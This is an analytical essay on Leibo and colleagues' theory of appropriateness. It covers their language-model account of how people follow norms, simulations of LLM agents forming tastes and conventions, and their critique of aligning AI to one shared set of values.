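# The theory of appropriateness of Leibo and colleagues: norms, cooperation and generative AI

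## The paper's question and its model of how people decide

The theory of appropriateness is an account of how people know what conduct, speech or dress suits a situation, and how that knowledge helps people who disagree live in one society. Joel Leibo of Google DeepMind published it in December 2024 with thirteen co-authors, most of them also at DeepMind. Their paper is more than a hundred pages long and covers psychology, then the theory of social norms, and finally the design of AI systems.

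Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024), in *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, start from what they call the fundamental political question: how can we live together? The "we" includes people who disagree about basic values and will go on disagreeing. In their view, a society holds together because it has ways of settling or preventing conflicts, such as courts, legislatures and a common sense of what is fitting, rather than because all its members share some deep goal. The same view underlies their criticism of AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act on people's intentions or values. They distinguish the appropriate from the good, pointing out that slavery rested on behaviour that people at the time found perfectly appropriate.

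To answer this question, Leibo and colleagues model one person making one decision, and they build this model from a language model. A language model is a neural network that predicts text. Given a sequence of words, it assigns a probability to every word, or piece of a word, that could come next. The software draws one of these, adds it to the sequence and repeats. The probabilities depend on the network's weights, which are numbers set by training on a huge body of text. One can change the output in two ways. Changing the prompt, which is the text given to the network, leaves the weights alone and works only while that text is there. Fine-tuning trains the network further on chosen examples and changes the weights, so the new behaviour persists without a reminder in the prompt.

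The language model is a computational model of a person, and one judges it like any other, by checking its predictions against data. In the talk *A Theory of Appropriateness with Applications to Generative Artificial Intelligence*, Leibo (2025) said that he was not claiming that people have a chatbot in their heads.

### Five facts about appropriateness

Leibo and colleagues set themselves five regularities to explain.

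1. Appropriateness depends on context, which covers the situation, the person's role and the culture. Loud talk is fine outdoors and rude in a cinema. A man may joke at his own father's expense, but a friend who agrees too heartily gives offence.
2. It is arbitrary, in the sense that the group could have settled on something else. Nothing ties black clothing to funerals except custom. People still care a great deal: one group of religious dissenters accepted persecution over whether to make the sign of the cross with two fingers or three.
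3. It is usually automatic. People lower their voices indoors without deciding to. In an example from the philosopher Peter Railton, two colleagues chat as they hurry across campus. One is senior, the other is up for promotion, and it occurs to neither of them to bring that up.
4. It can change fast. In experiments by Damon Centola and colleagues (2018), once roughly a quarter of a group held to a rival convention, everyone else went over to it.
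5. Sanctions back it, meaning expressions of social approval or disapproval. Someone in a bar will tell off an acquaintance for an ethnic slur without belonging to the group that the slur insults.

The "usually" in the third item matters because people sometimes have to think about what is appropriate. Railton also imagines one of these colleagues stranded overnight in Tokyo, where an old university friend lives. She would love to see him, but she does not know how he or his partner would react to an unexpected call, so she has to think about whether to make one. A model of appropriateness has to allow for both cases.

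Unlike the rest, the fifth fact follows directly from the theory's definition of a norm as behaviour that a society-wide pattern of sanctions supports. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2026) acknowledge this in *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality*, a shorter restatement of the theory. The fifth fact therefore cannot count as a test that the theory might have failed.

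### From observation to action

The model takes its plan of decision from James March and Johan Olsen, two theorists of political institutions. On their account people choose as if they had answered three questions:

1. What sort of situation am I in?
2. What kind of person am I?
3. What does someone like me do when things stand like this?

The questions describe what information goes into a choice and in what order, and people don't have to silently ask themselves each one. When a listener at the talk asked why the third question was not just "what should I do?", Leibo answered that with the longer wording, people use what they know about what everyone in a given role should do. Someone who becomes president already has an idea of how presidents behave and doesn't have to learn it by trial and error.

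The simulated person, Alice, lives in a world made of text, like a tabletop role-playing game in which a game master describes events and the players reply with what their characters do. Following the sociologist Erving Goffman, who wrote about everyday life as theatre, Leibo and colleagues treat Alice as an actor playing the part of Alice. The network predicts what Alice would do, and the simulation treats that prediction as her action.

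1. An observation arrives as a sentence and becomes the first item in the global workspace, the information that Alice has in mind at that moment. The workspace starts afresh with every observation.
2. The model forms a query from the workspace, searches Alice's memory with it, and copies in the stored item that resembles the query most closely.
3. The network, written p, receives the workspace together with a question such as "What kind of person is Alice?", and its answer joins the workspace. The authors call these questions summary functions. Retrievals and questions can follow one another in any order, and each result becomes part of the input to the next.
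4. A last question, for instance "What does Alice do next?", goes to the network, and the model samples an action from p(a | z). Here a is the action and z the content of the workspace, so the action is a random draw from the possible continuations, weighted by how probable each one is given everything in the workspace.
5. A record of the whole episode goes into memory, where later decisions can find it.

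The formula contains no term for memory. What Alice has stored but does not recall cannot affect step 4, however relevant it may be.

Leibo and colleagues give the example of Alice, who sees an apple and a banana on the table. She retrieves from memory that she is hungry and likes to eat apples, so the likely continuation is that she eats the apple. If she also recalls that her friend Bob told her a few minutes ago to save the apple for him, the likely continuation is that she eats the banana. She would probably also take the banana if she believed that eating apples was forbidden, but that belief would come to mind in all sorts of situations involving apples, while Bob's request concerns one apple on one occasion. In the restatement, Leibo and colleagues also expect the ban to lower the probability of eating the apple by more than the request does.

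They add two variations. In the first, a plate replaces the banana on the table. Alice will not try to eat it, although her memory contains nothing about plates being inedible, because the network's weights already contain that common sense. The second adds a preliminary question about how long it is until her next meal. If a feast begins in an hour, the most likely action may be to eat nothing. These are illustrations, not experiments, but they show what is unusual about the model. The taste of the apple and Bob's goodwill both enter it as sentences, and what happens next depends on how stories containing such sentences tend to continue. The model never weighs the two on a common scale.

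People follow too many rules to recall each one every time it applies, so the model includes a process called consolidation. When a person retrieves the same information often enough, it passes into the weights of that person's own network and can affect behaviour without appearing in the workspace. Leibo and colleagues model this as fine-tuning on the person's past retrievals and actions. For example, someone who hears several times that Paris is the capital of France at first remembers those occasions, and eventually knows the fact without recalling them. Someone who has been steadily encouraged to eat vegetables may at first recall "I am a vegetarian" at the butcher's and later stop noticing that meat is on sale.

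Deleting the memory can distinguish the two states, at least in a simulation. The behaviour disappears if the memory is deleted before consolidation but stays if it is deleted afterwards. Leibo and colleagues compare this with patients who have damage to the hippocampus, a brain structure involved in forming memories. These patients keep what they had consolidated before the injury but cannot store anything new for long. The mechanism is still a sketch, because the researchers leave to later empirical work what exactly the network should learn to predict during consolidation (the next observation, the result of an action, something another person knows).

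The model explains some of the five facts better than others. It easily explains context dependence, because everything in the workspace conditions the action. It explains automaticity best, because the same mechanism produces both a short, highly probable completion in a familiar situation and a long chain of questions on the night in Tokyo. The theory allows arbitrary norms, since a group could settle on either black or white for funerals. A model of Alice alone cannot show rapid change, which requires many such people, each of whose actions becomes a precedent in the memories of others.

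### The case against reward

Economists often model people as choosing whatever scores highest on a utility function. In reinforcement learning, a branch of AI, an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as it can. Both approaches explain behaviour as maximising a single number, a scalar. The model of Alice has no such number, and Leibo and colleagues argue that a theory of human behaviour can do without one. They do not deny that incentives work. A goal such as making money can be a sentence in the workspace and influence what follows, but it isn't a quantity that the person is built to maximise.

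Leibo and colleagues first argue that a predictive network can do anything a maximiser would do. Given a text that states that the goal of a game is to maximise r, describes the current state of play, and ends with the question of what the player does next, a sufficiently powerful network will continue with the move most likely to maximise r, perhaps after some lines of reasoning.

Leibo and colleagues also argue from parsimony. Both kinds of theory need a network that holds practical and social common sense, they say, but the reward theory needs a reward function as well. Reward functions are hard to write, and one that suits one study rarely suits the next. Leibo and colleagues compare reward functions to Ptolemy's epicycles, the extra circles that made earth-centred astronomy match the observed movements of the planets.

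The last part concerns taste. Standard reward theories start from preferences and derive behaviour from them, so they explain little about why someone prefers 16th-century Mongolian folk music to electronic dance music. In the model, a person who asks "what kind of person am I?" finds many memories of happily listening to the folk music and few of the dance music, and concludes that they prefer the folk music. Those memories come from home, school and friends. The philosopher J. L. Mackie made the same point about morals when he argued that people approve of monogamy because they live monogamously, and mostly not the other way round.

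The first step of the argument establishes less than it seems to. That a predictor can imitate a maximiser shows how much the theory can express, but a theory that can express any behaviour, given the right prompt, has not yet explained why people behave one way and not another. The step also depends mostly on the assumption that the predictor is "sufficiently powerful". Leibo and colleagues grant part of this, writing that both approaches are general enough to account for all the facts, and they rest their case on simplicity alone. The paper treats the equivalence of the two approaches as obvious after a little thought, but Leibo was more cautious in the talk. He spoke of a "deep equivalence" between this model and others, and said the theory would count as successful only once it had been shown to capture what reinforcement learning models capture.

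The argument therefore depends on which theory is simpler, and that depends on the rival. The point about the extra reward function is fair against a reinforcement learning agent that also carries a large pretrained network. But a textbook utility function fits on one line and predicts that people buy less when prices rise, and it is hard to see how a network with billions of weights is a simpler assumption. The network has also learned from text by people who wanted things, so it already contains whatever regularities their wants produced, and most chat models have gone through reinforcement learning as well. Until Alice's tastes grow out of a simulated past, a modeller who writes "Alice likes to eat apples" is supplying a preference by hand, in English instead of numbers.

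Reward theorists can also respond by inferring the reward function from what people do instead of assuming it. In the restatement, Leibo and colleagues reply that this method assumes a fixed reward, so it fails when someone who used to choose rock starts to choose electronic music. Reward theorists can let the reward change with context or over a slower timescale. In the original paper, Leibo and colleagues concede that such repairs work within limits, but object that more and more of them are needed. Their argument is strongest here, because changes in taste are common and the predictor handles them with parts it already has.

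The restatement also treats maximising as something people learn to do. On this account, economists and managers learn to list their options, work out the consequences and take the option with the highest expected value because their colleagues expect it of them. Skilled people elsewhere may manage without this procedure. Leibo and colleagues cite a 2021 study of Hadza bow makers in Tanzania, who hunt successfully with their bows but did not know some of the trade-offs in the design and mostly justified their choices with remarks like "it is the Hadza way". This fits March and Olsen's third question well, but it doesn't rule out reward, since a person can be rewarded for copying the elders.

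The reply on dopamine is the weakest of the set. Much of the appeal of reward theories in neuroscience comes from findings that dopamine cells respond to the gap between the reward an animal expected and the reward it got. Leibo and colleagues admit that their theory suggests no immediate role for dopamine. They instead propose other links to psychology, in which a weak network would correspond to poor stored knowledge, and a faulty chain of reasoning to poor planning or executive function. They consider these links just as interesting, and they may be, but the paper claims to cover all the data traditionally explained with reward, and those include the dopamine recordings. The brain evidence they cite, such as the finding that language models predict activity in the brain's language areas, concerns how people process speech and bears much less on how they choose.

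### Fifty agents and a handbag

A simulation can at least illustrate the claim about taste. Cross, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2026), including Leibo, built one in *A Generative Model of Conspicuous Consumption and Status Signaling*. They created 50 agents with invented life stories set in Los Angeles, ran them all on Google's Gemma-3-27B language model, and had each one work through March and Olsen's questions before acting. On each of five simulated days, the agents traded for five rounds in a market for food, gadgets, clothing and accessories. An agent with no food received a message that it was starving. In the evening, the agents went on first dates. Each read a description of one thing the other was wearing, the two talked for 80 turns, and the encounter went into their memory before the next day's market. A control group only traded. The researchers ran each version ten times.

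Status goods such as Chanel handbags and Rolex watches made up about 35% of purchases among the agents that dated and 21% among those that did not. The gap was wider for bids, at 31% and 12%. Agents that had daily events but no dates behaved much like the control group, which suggests that the dates caused the difference. Demand for most goods fell as prices rose, as it does in real markets. The exception was the Labubu, a plush toy that became a worldwide craze in 2025, after the model's main training data ended. A 1% rise in its price went with a rise of about 1.45% in the quantity demanded.

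To test whether the agents wanted status goods because they were expensive, Cross and colleagues froze all prices at their starting level and kept the dates. Purchases of status goods rose to 48%. They conclude that social exposure drives demand and that cost does not. The first claim is well supported, but the second goes too far. A Chanel handbag is still expensive at its starting price, and ordinary economics also predicts that people buy more of a thing when its price cannot climb. The frozen prices do rule out that demand depended on watching the price rise.

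The result could also reflect training text that describes Chanel as prestigious. When invented brands replaced the real ones, status goods still made up 29% of purchases with dates and 18% without. This control is useful but incomplete, because the invented goods kept similar descriptions and price levels, and a name like "Serrurier Juliette Handbag" still suggests luxury to a language model.

Two further experiments examined how tastes spread. On the sixth day of the first, the researchers introduced "influencer" agents told to disparage mainstream luxury and praise either streetwear or hipster goods. Demand for the favoured style rose sharply, and a vintage film camera drew 54 bids on a single day of one run. The Chanel handbag kept its high price, evidently because the agents' old memories still influenced them. In the second experiment, the agents chose between actions with no market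 price. When the agents went on dates, the share of choices in which they reposted a politically charged video rose from 29% to 42%, and the share in which they made large public donations to charity rose from 26% to 35%.

These results show that agents built on the theory can acquire tastes from those around them without anyone writing a reward function for luxury, but not that people acquire tastes in the same way. The study had no human participants and no reward-maximising agents for comparison. Cross and colleagues note that language models' answers vary too little and that the models carry biases from their training data, some of which overlaps with the effects under study. They rank forecasting new human behaviour as the strongest evidence such a simulation could offer, but they have not yet attempted it.

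## How conventions and sanctions produce norms

Leibo and colleagues first define a convention, then a sanction and finally a norm. Under a norm, people think it wrong to deviate, and this applies between strangers as well as friends. A taste for Chanel handbags, by contrast, can spread through a group without anyone thinking it wrong to carry a different bag.

### Conventions

The theory takes its idea of a convention from the philosopher Ruth Millikan. A convention is a pattern of behaviour that people reproduce mainly because others have done it before. English speakers answer the phone with "hello", for example, but any other word would do. People reproduce a pattern when their behaviour would have been different if the earlier behaviour had been different. This doesn't require imitation. Drivers keep to one side of the road to avoid oncoming traffic, and a factory cuts its bolts to fit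 the nuts already on sale.

Since the simulated Alice acts on what she remembers, one can test for a convention by editing her memory. Take all her memories of people answering the phone with "hello", herself included, and rewrite a share f of them so that the person says "duck duck duck" (the example is the paper's own). Let p(hello | f) be the probability that Alice says "hello" the next time the phone rings. She is sensitive to the convention if three things hold:

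- p(hello | f = 1) < p(hello | f = 0). Rewriting all the memories makes "hello" less likely.
- p(hello | f = 1) < p(duck | f = 1). After the rewriting, the new phrase is more likely than the old one.
- p(duck | f) < p(duck | g) whenever f < g. The more memories one rewrites, the likelier the new phrase becomes.

Two phrases have the same meaning here if swapping one for the other barely changes the network's predictions, so "hi" counts as "hello". The following numbers are invented, but they satisfy all three conditions.

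| Share of memories rewritten | Probability of "hello" | Probability of "duck duck duck" |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.95 | 0.00 |
| 50% | 0.55 | 0.40 |
| 75% | 0.25 | 0.70 |
| 100% | 0.02 | 0.93 |

Here, somewhere between half and three quarters of Alice's memories must provide precedent for the new phrase before she says it at least 60% of the time.

Many conventions need several people to do their parts at once, so a single passenger who doesn't know how to behave on the London Underground can hold up everyone else. Leibo and colleagues multiply the individual probabilities to get the probability that the whole group succeeds. Ten people who are each 99% reliable succeed together about 90% of the time, but ten who are each 90% reliable succeed only about 35% of the time. If the ten people who are 99% reliable have to get through ten steps in a row, their chance falls to about 37%. Leibo and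 colleagues respond to this fragility by arguing that any act with a similar meaning will do, which brings each person's probability of doing their part close to 1.

Leibo and colleagues exclude skills from conventions. People decorate in red and green at Christmas because others do, whereas a woodworker cuts a joint a certain way because the joint holds. The memory test alone can't separate the two, since an apprentice who remembered only bad joints would probably cut bad joints too. One also has to know why the person follows the precedent, and there can be more than one reason. The Hadza bow makers, for instance, followed precedent, and their bows also worked.

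A convention's scope is the set of people who reproduce it. The scope can be as narrow as two friends or a family. The widest scope in a society is called generic, and it includes people who have never met.

### Sanctions and norms

A sanction is any act or utterance that conveys social approval or disapproval. The test again involves memory. Add to Alice's memories of some act a memory that somebody disapproved of it, and the act becomes less likely:

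p(act | memory with the disapproval) < p(act | memory without it)

For approval the inequality is reversed. In another invented example, there is a 30% chance that Alice will take a phone call in a quiet train carriage. A friend then tells her that a whole carriage glared at a man who did so, and the chance drops to 10%, although nobody has ever glared at Alice. The main difference between a sanction and a punishment in reinforcement learning is that the punishment affects only the agent that receives it. When someone complains to a friend about the prime minister, the friend learns something about how prime ministers should behave, even though the complaint does not affect the prime minister.

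In their 2026 restatement, Leibo and colleagues also give a stricter wording, in which a sanction reverses which of two options is more likely. This seems too strict, because a frown that made Alice hesitate but did not change which option was more likely would not count as a sanction, although it plainly conveys disapproval.

What counts as disapproval depends on convention. The anthropologist Jean Briggs, living with an Inuit group in northern Canada, failed to recognise repeated warnings against showing emotion in public, so her hosts had to make them increasingly harsh. People are also selective about what they sanction. Mathew and Boyd (2014) told members of the Turkana, nomadic herders in Kenya, about imaginary warriors who had performed badly in a cattle raid. The listeners were more willing to criticise a warrior, or refuse to lend him an animal, if he had been cowardly than if he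 had been unskilled.

The definition of a norm combines conventions and sanctions. Choosing one act over another in a given context is normative when at least one generic convention encourages the first act, discourages the second, or both. The sanctioning must be conventional, but the behaviour itself need not be, as the paper's examples show.

| Pattern | Do people follow it mainly because of precedent? | Does a society-wide convention of sanctions support it? |
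|---|---|---|
| Driving on the correct side of the road | Yes | Yes |
| Skilful woodworking | No | Yes |
| Cutting bolts to fit existing nuts | Yes | No |
| One family's rule of washing hands on coming home | Yes | No, only the family's own |

Leibo and colleagues distinguish norms from the customs of friends and relatives, which depend on what those particular people have done before. If Bob bought the last round in the pub, it is Alice's turn, and two friends may insult each other in ways that would shock a stranger. One person can also change these customs alone, since a single betrayal can end a friendship and the customs that went with it.

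Norms should be more stable, because each expression of disapproval discourages the behaviour and sets a precedent for disapproving of it again. Leibo and colleagues therefore conjecture that populations tend to keep their norms and that newcomers who can recognise disapproval adopt them. These are conjectures rather than theorems because the definitions don't specify how strong either effect is.

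### Explicit and implicit norms

People can state an explicit norm, such as a law or a proverb, in words that the whole community shares. They apply and recognise an implicit norm but cannot state it in a standard form. For example, Japanese people sit further apart in conversation than Venezuelans, with Americans in between, yet few people could say what the correct distance is.

Explicit and implicit norms can conflict. On one road, the posted speed limit is 65 miles per hour, but drivers expect one another to do 75. Alice may drive at 65 when she thinks of herself as law-abiding, and at 75 when she is late or somebody honks at her. Both patterns of sanctions exist, and which one prevails depends on what is in her workspace at the time. The example is a little awkward because "people do 75 here" is as easy to say as the number on the sign. But the implicit norm lacks an agreed wording that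 everyone could appeal to, as they can to the law.

According to Leibo and colleagues, a person follows an explicit norm by recalling it and reasoning from it, whereas consolidation has already stored an implicit norm in the weights of the person's network. They use this to explain what the psychologist Jonathan Haidt calls moral dumbfounding. Haidt and his colleagues asked people about acts such as eating one's dead pet dog, or cleaning a toilet with the national flag in private. Many condemned the act, then looked for a reason and dropped it when reminded of the facts (the dog was fully cooked, so nobody would get sick). They stuttered or laughed at their failure to find a reason, but still thought the act was wrong. On Leibo and colleagues' account, an implicit norm produced the verdict, and it conflicted with an explicit norm the same people held, that acts which are neither harmful nor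 unfair are permissible.

Leibo and colleagues infer from such cases that when implicit and explicit norms conflict, people usually follow the implicit norm in private and, in public, whichever norm carries the more serious sanctions. The claim about private conduct goes beyond the evidence. Someone who decides that a harmless act must be permissible is not dumbfounded, so the examples include only people who followed the implicit norm. Leibo and colleagues also cite patients with damage to the orbitofrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain. Some of these patients make sexual remarks to the staff who are studying them, although they can behave properly with effort. The paper interprets this as a loss of implicit norms, but a loss of self-control would look much the same.

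### How many people it takes to change a norm

If one person starts answering the phone with "duck duck duck", everyone's memory, including that person's own, still contains thousands of hellos. The new behaviour adds very little precedent, and it also brings disapproval where sanctions support the old behaviour. Leibo and colleagues conclude that individuals cannot change a convention or a norm alone, but a large enough fraction of people acting together can. *A research agenda for the study of social norm change* (Andrighetto and Vriens, 2022) points out that moving first often has bad consequences for the person who does it, even when many people share reasons to change. People who dislike a norm may therefore keep quiet until they see that the consequences of breaking it have become less severe, and then abandon it all at once.

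Laws are easier to change than informal norms because a legal system has rules for changing its rules. Laws can also alter informal norms. American states legalised same-sex marriage at different times, which allowed Ofosu and colleagues (2019) to show that legalisation itself affected people's attitudes.

The best-known evidence for a threshold comes from *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (Centola, Becker and colleagues, 2018). The researchers recruited 194 people online and divided them into ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round, the software paired group members at random, showed each pair a picture of a face, and asked both people to name it. They earned money if their names matched and lost money if they didn't. Players saw only their own and their partner's choices, and did not know how large the group was. Every group soon settled on one name. The researchers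 then added confederates who always used a different one.

In each of the five pairs of groups, one group had a minority below 25% and the other had a minority of 25% or more. With the smaller minorities, on average only 6% of the other players were using the new name by the final round. Minorities of 25% to 27% converted between 72% and 100% of the others, and a minority of 31% converted everyone. In one pair, the successful minority had just one more confederate than the unsuccessful one. Leibo and colleagues overstate the result slightly when they write that the entire group changes once the minority reaches about 25%.

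Centola and colleagues warn that 25% is not a universal value. They predicted the threshold from a model in which it depends on how many past rounds people remember, and they note that real people are attached to their customs in ways that players naming a face are not. The experiment also bears on only half of the theory, because players were paid but received no approval or disapproval, so they changed a convention and not a norm in Leibo and colleagues' sense. The players in Centola's model choose whichever name has the highest expected reward given what they remember. A reward theory therefore predicted a specific value for the tipping point, whereas Leibo and colleagues say only that some large threshold exists.

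Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, had language models play a similar game. They ran groups of 24 agents, all using the same model (one of three versions of Meta's Llama, or Claude 3.5 Sonnet). Two randomly chosen agents at a time each picked one of ten letters, gaining 100 points if they matched and losing 50 if they did not. Each agent's prompt listed its last five rounds and did not mention a group. Each group converged on a single letter, and all but those using the oldest model did so by the fifteenth round. Groups of 200 also reached agreement.

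Some letters became the convention more often than others, even when individual agents had no preference among them. The researchers traced the cause in a version with only two letters, Q and M. Agents based on Llama 3.1 chose M 50.8% of the time in their first round, indistinguishable from chance. After that they almost always kept a letter that had worked and dropped one that had not. By the third round they chose M about 56% of the time, because they reacted differently to histories that were identical except that Q and M were swapped. The difference grew in later rounds.

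Flint Ashery and colleagues then added agents that always chose the rival letter. The share needed to overturn the convention ranged from 2% to 67%, depending on the model and on which letter was established. The 2% came from groups of 48, so it was a single agent. Some Llama 3.1 groups abandoned the weaker letter without any such agents. The restatement cites this experiment as evidence that changing a convention takes a critical mass, but the last two results are exceptions to the rule that one individual cannot change a convention. They suggest that the rule holds only when the established pattern is about as attractive as its rival.

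Barrie and Törnberg objected that the models might have recognised a well-known game from their training data and reproduced its usual outcome. In their *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025), Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli answer that every model they asked identified the game as having two players. An agent following the standard advice for two players would stick to the first letter that worked, so different pairs would get stuck on different letters. They add that an agent carrying out a known solution would not abandon an established letter for one favoured by a minority. The second point is persuasive, because memorisation does not easily explain the reversals. But the minority needed to overturn a convention ranged from 2% to 67% in models, against roughly 25% in people, which is a reason not to treat a language model as a stand-in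 for a person in studies of how fast norms change.

### Reasoning as a norm

In the restatement, Leibo and colleagues extend the definition to thinking. They say that every community has epistemic norms, which are standards for what counts as a good argument or good evidence. For a given group, one statement justifies another if the group's standards allow the step from the first to the second. On this view, rationality means reasoning and acting in line with the dominant standards of one's culture and context. For example, journals reject papers that violate the axioms of expected utility, which enforces economists' habit of comparing expected values.

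Leibo and colleagues describe scientific revolutions, as the historian Thomas Kuhn presented them, in the same terms. Reviewers and funders turn down work that breaks with the ruling assumptions, until supporters of a new approach set up their own journals and find their own reviewers. As evidence that reasoning depends on context, as norms do, they cite the Wason selection task, a laboratory puzzle about an abstract rule. People often fail to infer "not P" from "if P then Q" and "not Q" in this task, yet they do so easily in an argument. This shows that context matters, but not that sanctions are responsible, since people might simply reason better about familiar things.

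The claim also applies to the theory itself. Leibo and colleagues prefer it to reward theories because they consider it simpler, but a preference for simplicity is one of the standards of reasoning they describe as local and changeable. An economist whose colleagues value exact predictions more than simplicity would have no reason to accept the argument. Leibo and colleagues answer, following the philosopher Richard Rorty, that one can judge a theory only by its usefulness, and they do not claim to describe how humans "really are". Once a community has a goal, it can compare standards by how well they serve that goal, as forecasters do when they keep score of their predictions.

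This answer is consistent, but it makes the case for the theory more modest, because usefulness depends on the task. A theory that helps people design chatbots may be of little use for predicting prices. The answer is also hard to reconcile with the restatement's conclusion that Occam's razor favors the theory, which seems meant to apply to everyone. And a good standard needs more than approval, because a bridge built on a mistaken calculation still falls down even if the calculation was popular. Leibo and colleagues partly allow for this, noting that scientific communities developed standards that rely on feedback from the physical world.

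### Two hard cases

Suppose half of a society disapproves of phone calls on trains, and the other half disapproves of people who complain about them. Whether this society has a norm about phone calls depends on what "generic" means, and Leibo and colleagues define it in two ways. In one place, they call a convention generic if everyone takes part in reproducing it. The divided society would then have no norm about phone calls, and hardly any large society would have norms about anything. If we multiply the probabilities, as the paper does, a thousand people who are each 99.9% reliable would all do their part only about 37% of the time. Elsewhere, they describe a generic scope as one that includes much of society. Half is arguably enough, and the definition requires only one such convention, so both making the call and refraining from it would be normative. The restatement requires "a large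 enough fraction" but gives no figure.

It is hard to treat the two halves as separate communities, each with its own norm, because they ride the same trains and norms are supposed to govern strangers who meet. The loose definition matters more here than it usually would, because the theory sets out to explain how people who disagree live together. The theory works best where most people agree on what to sanction, even if they disagree about deeper values.

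Leibo and colleagues accept that appropriate behaviour can be morally bad, and they cite slavery as an example. On the "much of society" reading, slavery was normative in the societies that practised it. On the "everyone" reading it was not, because the enslaved disapproved of it, but by that standard most other norms would not count as norms either. Leibo and colleagues also give milder present-day examples, such as the unrewarding office tasks that fall more often to women.

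A theory can describe norms without endorsing them, but this defence fits less easily with what Leibo and colleagues write about moral language. On their account, someone who calls an act moral asserts that the community approves of it and disapproves of the opposite. An abolitionist who called slavery wrong in a society that approved of it would then have been saying something false. Leibo and colleagues could answer that moral talk is itself a sanction, so the abolitionist was trying to change the community's approval rather than report it. That answer still doesn't explain why anyone should have listened to the abolitionist.

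Someone deciding which norms to follow needs a way to tell the abolitionist's cause from a bad one. The theory explains how either could win, and it includes the idea that norms often serve collective flourishing. Leibo and colleagues think it plausible that norms against harm and inequality help keep a society stable, but they decline to say whether any moral truths are universal. Stability would be a poor test of a norm, since slave-owning societies lasted for centuries.

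*I Know I Should*, by Leibo, Levine and colleagues, summarises a 2025 symposium at which the psychologist Sydney Levine presented a rival account. In her account, morality is a search for agreements that benefit each person involved, and everyday moral rules are shortcuts to those agreements. This provides a test for norms, which slavery fails because the enslaved would have had no reason to agree to it. Leibo and colleagues cannot simply borrow the test, however, because Levine starts from self-interested rational actors, and their own theory is meant to do without them.

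## The argument against aligning AI to one set of values

Leibo and colleagues apply their account of norms to AI safety. In the original paper, they complain that alignment research tends to treat a society as a group of people who share one deep, perhaps hidden, goal that an AI could discover and serve. Their argument against this view has four steps.

1. Some disagreements about values would remain even if everyone had full information and reasoned well.
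2. Societies hold together without such agreement, because they can settle or prevent conflicts.
3. Anyone who builds a single standard of values into an AI that everybody uses therefore imposes some groups' values on the rest.
4. So developers should design AI to keep conflicts manageable, and stop looking for values that everyone shares.

On this view, every decision about a shared AI system creates winners and losers, and a society has to keep the losers engaged. The political philosopher Michael Walzer has described how voting does this. People who lose a vote, he writes, concede only that the winning policy is the right one to enforce for the moment, not that the policy itself is right.

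### Would everyone agree in the end?

The main example of the view that Leibo and colleagues reject comes from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote twenty years before them. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) proposed that a superintelligent AI should act on what humanity would want "if we knew more, thought faster" and were closer to the people we would like to be. The AI would act on those wishes where they agree.

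Yudkowsky illustrated the idea with a story about religious fundamentalists who are close to completing the first superintelligent AI. They imagine that an atheist had got there first, and ask what argument could persuade the atheist not to tilt the AI towards the future atheists prefer. The atheist asks the same about them. Each side accepts the other's argument and refrains from imposing its morality, and they turn out to share a single extrapolated volition. Leibo and colleagues recommend the essay because Yudkowsky openly states what they think alignment researchers often assume, namely that moral disagreements come from misunderstanding, too little time to think, or impulses that our better selves would reject.

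The story also supports a reading closer to Leibo and colleagues' view. Two parties who agree not to rig the AI have agreed on a procedure, and they can still disagree about God. In *What I Think, If Not Why*, Yudkowsky too wrote that the builders of a friendly AI must not fill it with causes they happen to favour, such as libertarianism or socialism. He and Leibo both want to stop programmers from doing this, but they disagree about whether humanity has enough in common for an AI to find. Yudkowsky's definition doesn't specify how many people must agree before their wishes count as coherent, and Leibo and colleagues' definition of a generic convention has much the same gap.

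Leibo and colleagues prefer Walzer's account of morality, which contrasts a culture's detailed "thick" morality with "thin" principles that apply across cultures. People grow up with the whole of their own culture's morality, rather than starting from a thin core and adding local customs to it. Breaking a purely local rule feels just as wrong to them as breaking a rule that every culture has, and they can't easily tell the two kinds of rule apart. Leibo and colleagues conclude that a morality that pleased everyone would have to be thin, if one exists at all.

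Walzer was more positive about thin morality than this suggests. According to *Defending Liberalism through Thick and Thin*, a review of his book in Law & Liberty, he held that cultures agree in objecting to tyranny, brutality and the oppression of the poor, and that this agreement lets people march in support of strangers abroad. He denied only that this shared morality can stand alone, since it consists of features that recur in many thick moralities. So one can accept Walzer's account and still think that cultures share a few prohibitions, which may be enough for some purposes.

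In a 2025 follow-up paper, *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome quilt*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues call the assumption of eventual agreement the Axiom of Rational Convergence. According to this axiom, rational agents will end up with the same beliefs and values if they have enough time, information and reasoning ability, and are free from bias and coercion. They compare it to Euclid's axiom about parallel lines. Geometers who replaced that axiom got other consistent geometries, suited to other surfaces, and Leibo and colleagues suspect that one can likewise drop convergence and keep the rest of AI safety. The title comes from Richard Rorty, who thought that moral progress was more like sewing a large quilt than seeing a truth more clearly.

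This sharpens the first step of the argument by turning a claim about people into an assumption that a theorist may adopt or refuse, and by extending the doubt from values to facts. Since standards of evidence are norms too, Leibo and colleagues decline to assume that people would converge on any kind of question. They don't keep to this later in the paper, where they take a narrower position that is easier to defend. There they separate disagreements that better information could resolve from those that come from incompatible values, and recommend managing conflict only for the latter.

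As evidence that disagreement lasts, Leibo and colleagues cite research on the different moral foundations of liberals and conservatives, and on people's tendency to reason towards conclusions they already favour. They also note that Christians believe in an indivisible soul while Buddhists deny that there is one, and that some societies think a fair division is an equal one while others go by need, effort or rank. All of this evidence comes from people with limited time and information and ordinary biases, so it can't show whether people would agree without those limits. But if people will still disagree while developers are building these systems, the developers face the same problem either way.

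### Managing conflict also takes some agreement

Leibo and colleagues argue that cooperation does not require shared values. Their example is a legislature, whose members can disagree about nearly everything and still pass laws because they follow the same procedures. The argument has drawn little published criticism, but Moore and Gottlieb, in their Stanford course slides *Appropriateness*, quote a comment objecting that people with different objectives can live in harmony only "so long as we are all aligned on what exactly is appropriate".

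The legislature partly solves this problem, since people can agree on a voting procedure more easily than on the purpose of life. But they still have to agree on something, and the society divided over phone calls on trains had no such agreement. In the 2025 paper, Leibo and colleagues reply that a system can be stable without everyone's approval. People may obey a judge because they accept the process, because they benefit from the system, out of habit, or because the state forces them to. Their example of force is the desegregation of American schools, which the federal government enforced after the Supreme Court's decision in *Brown v. Board of Education*.

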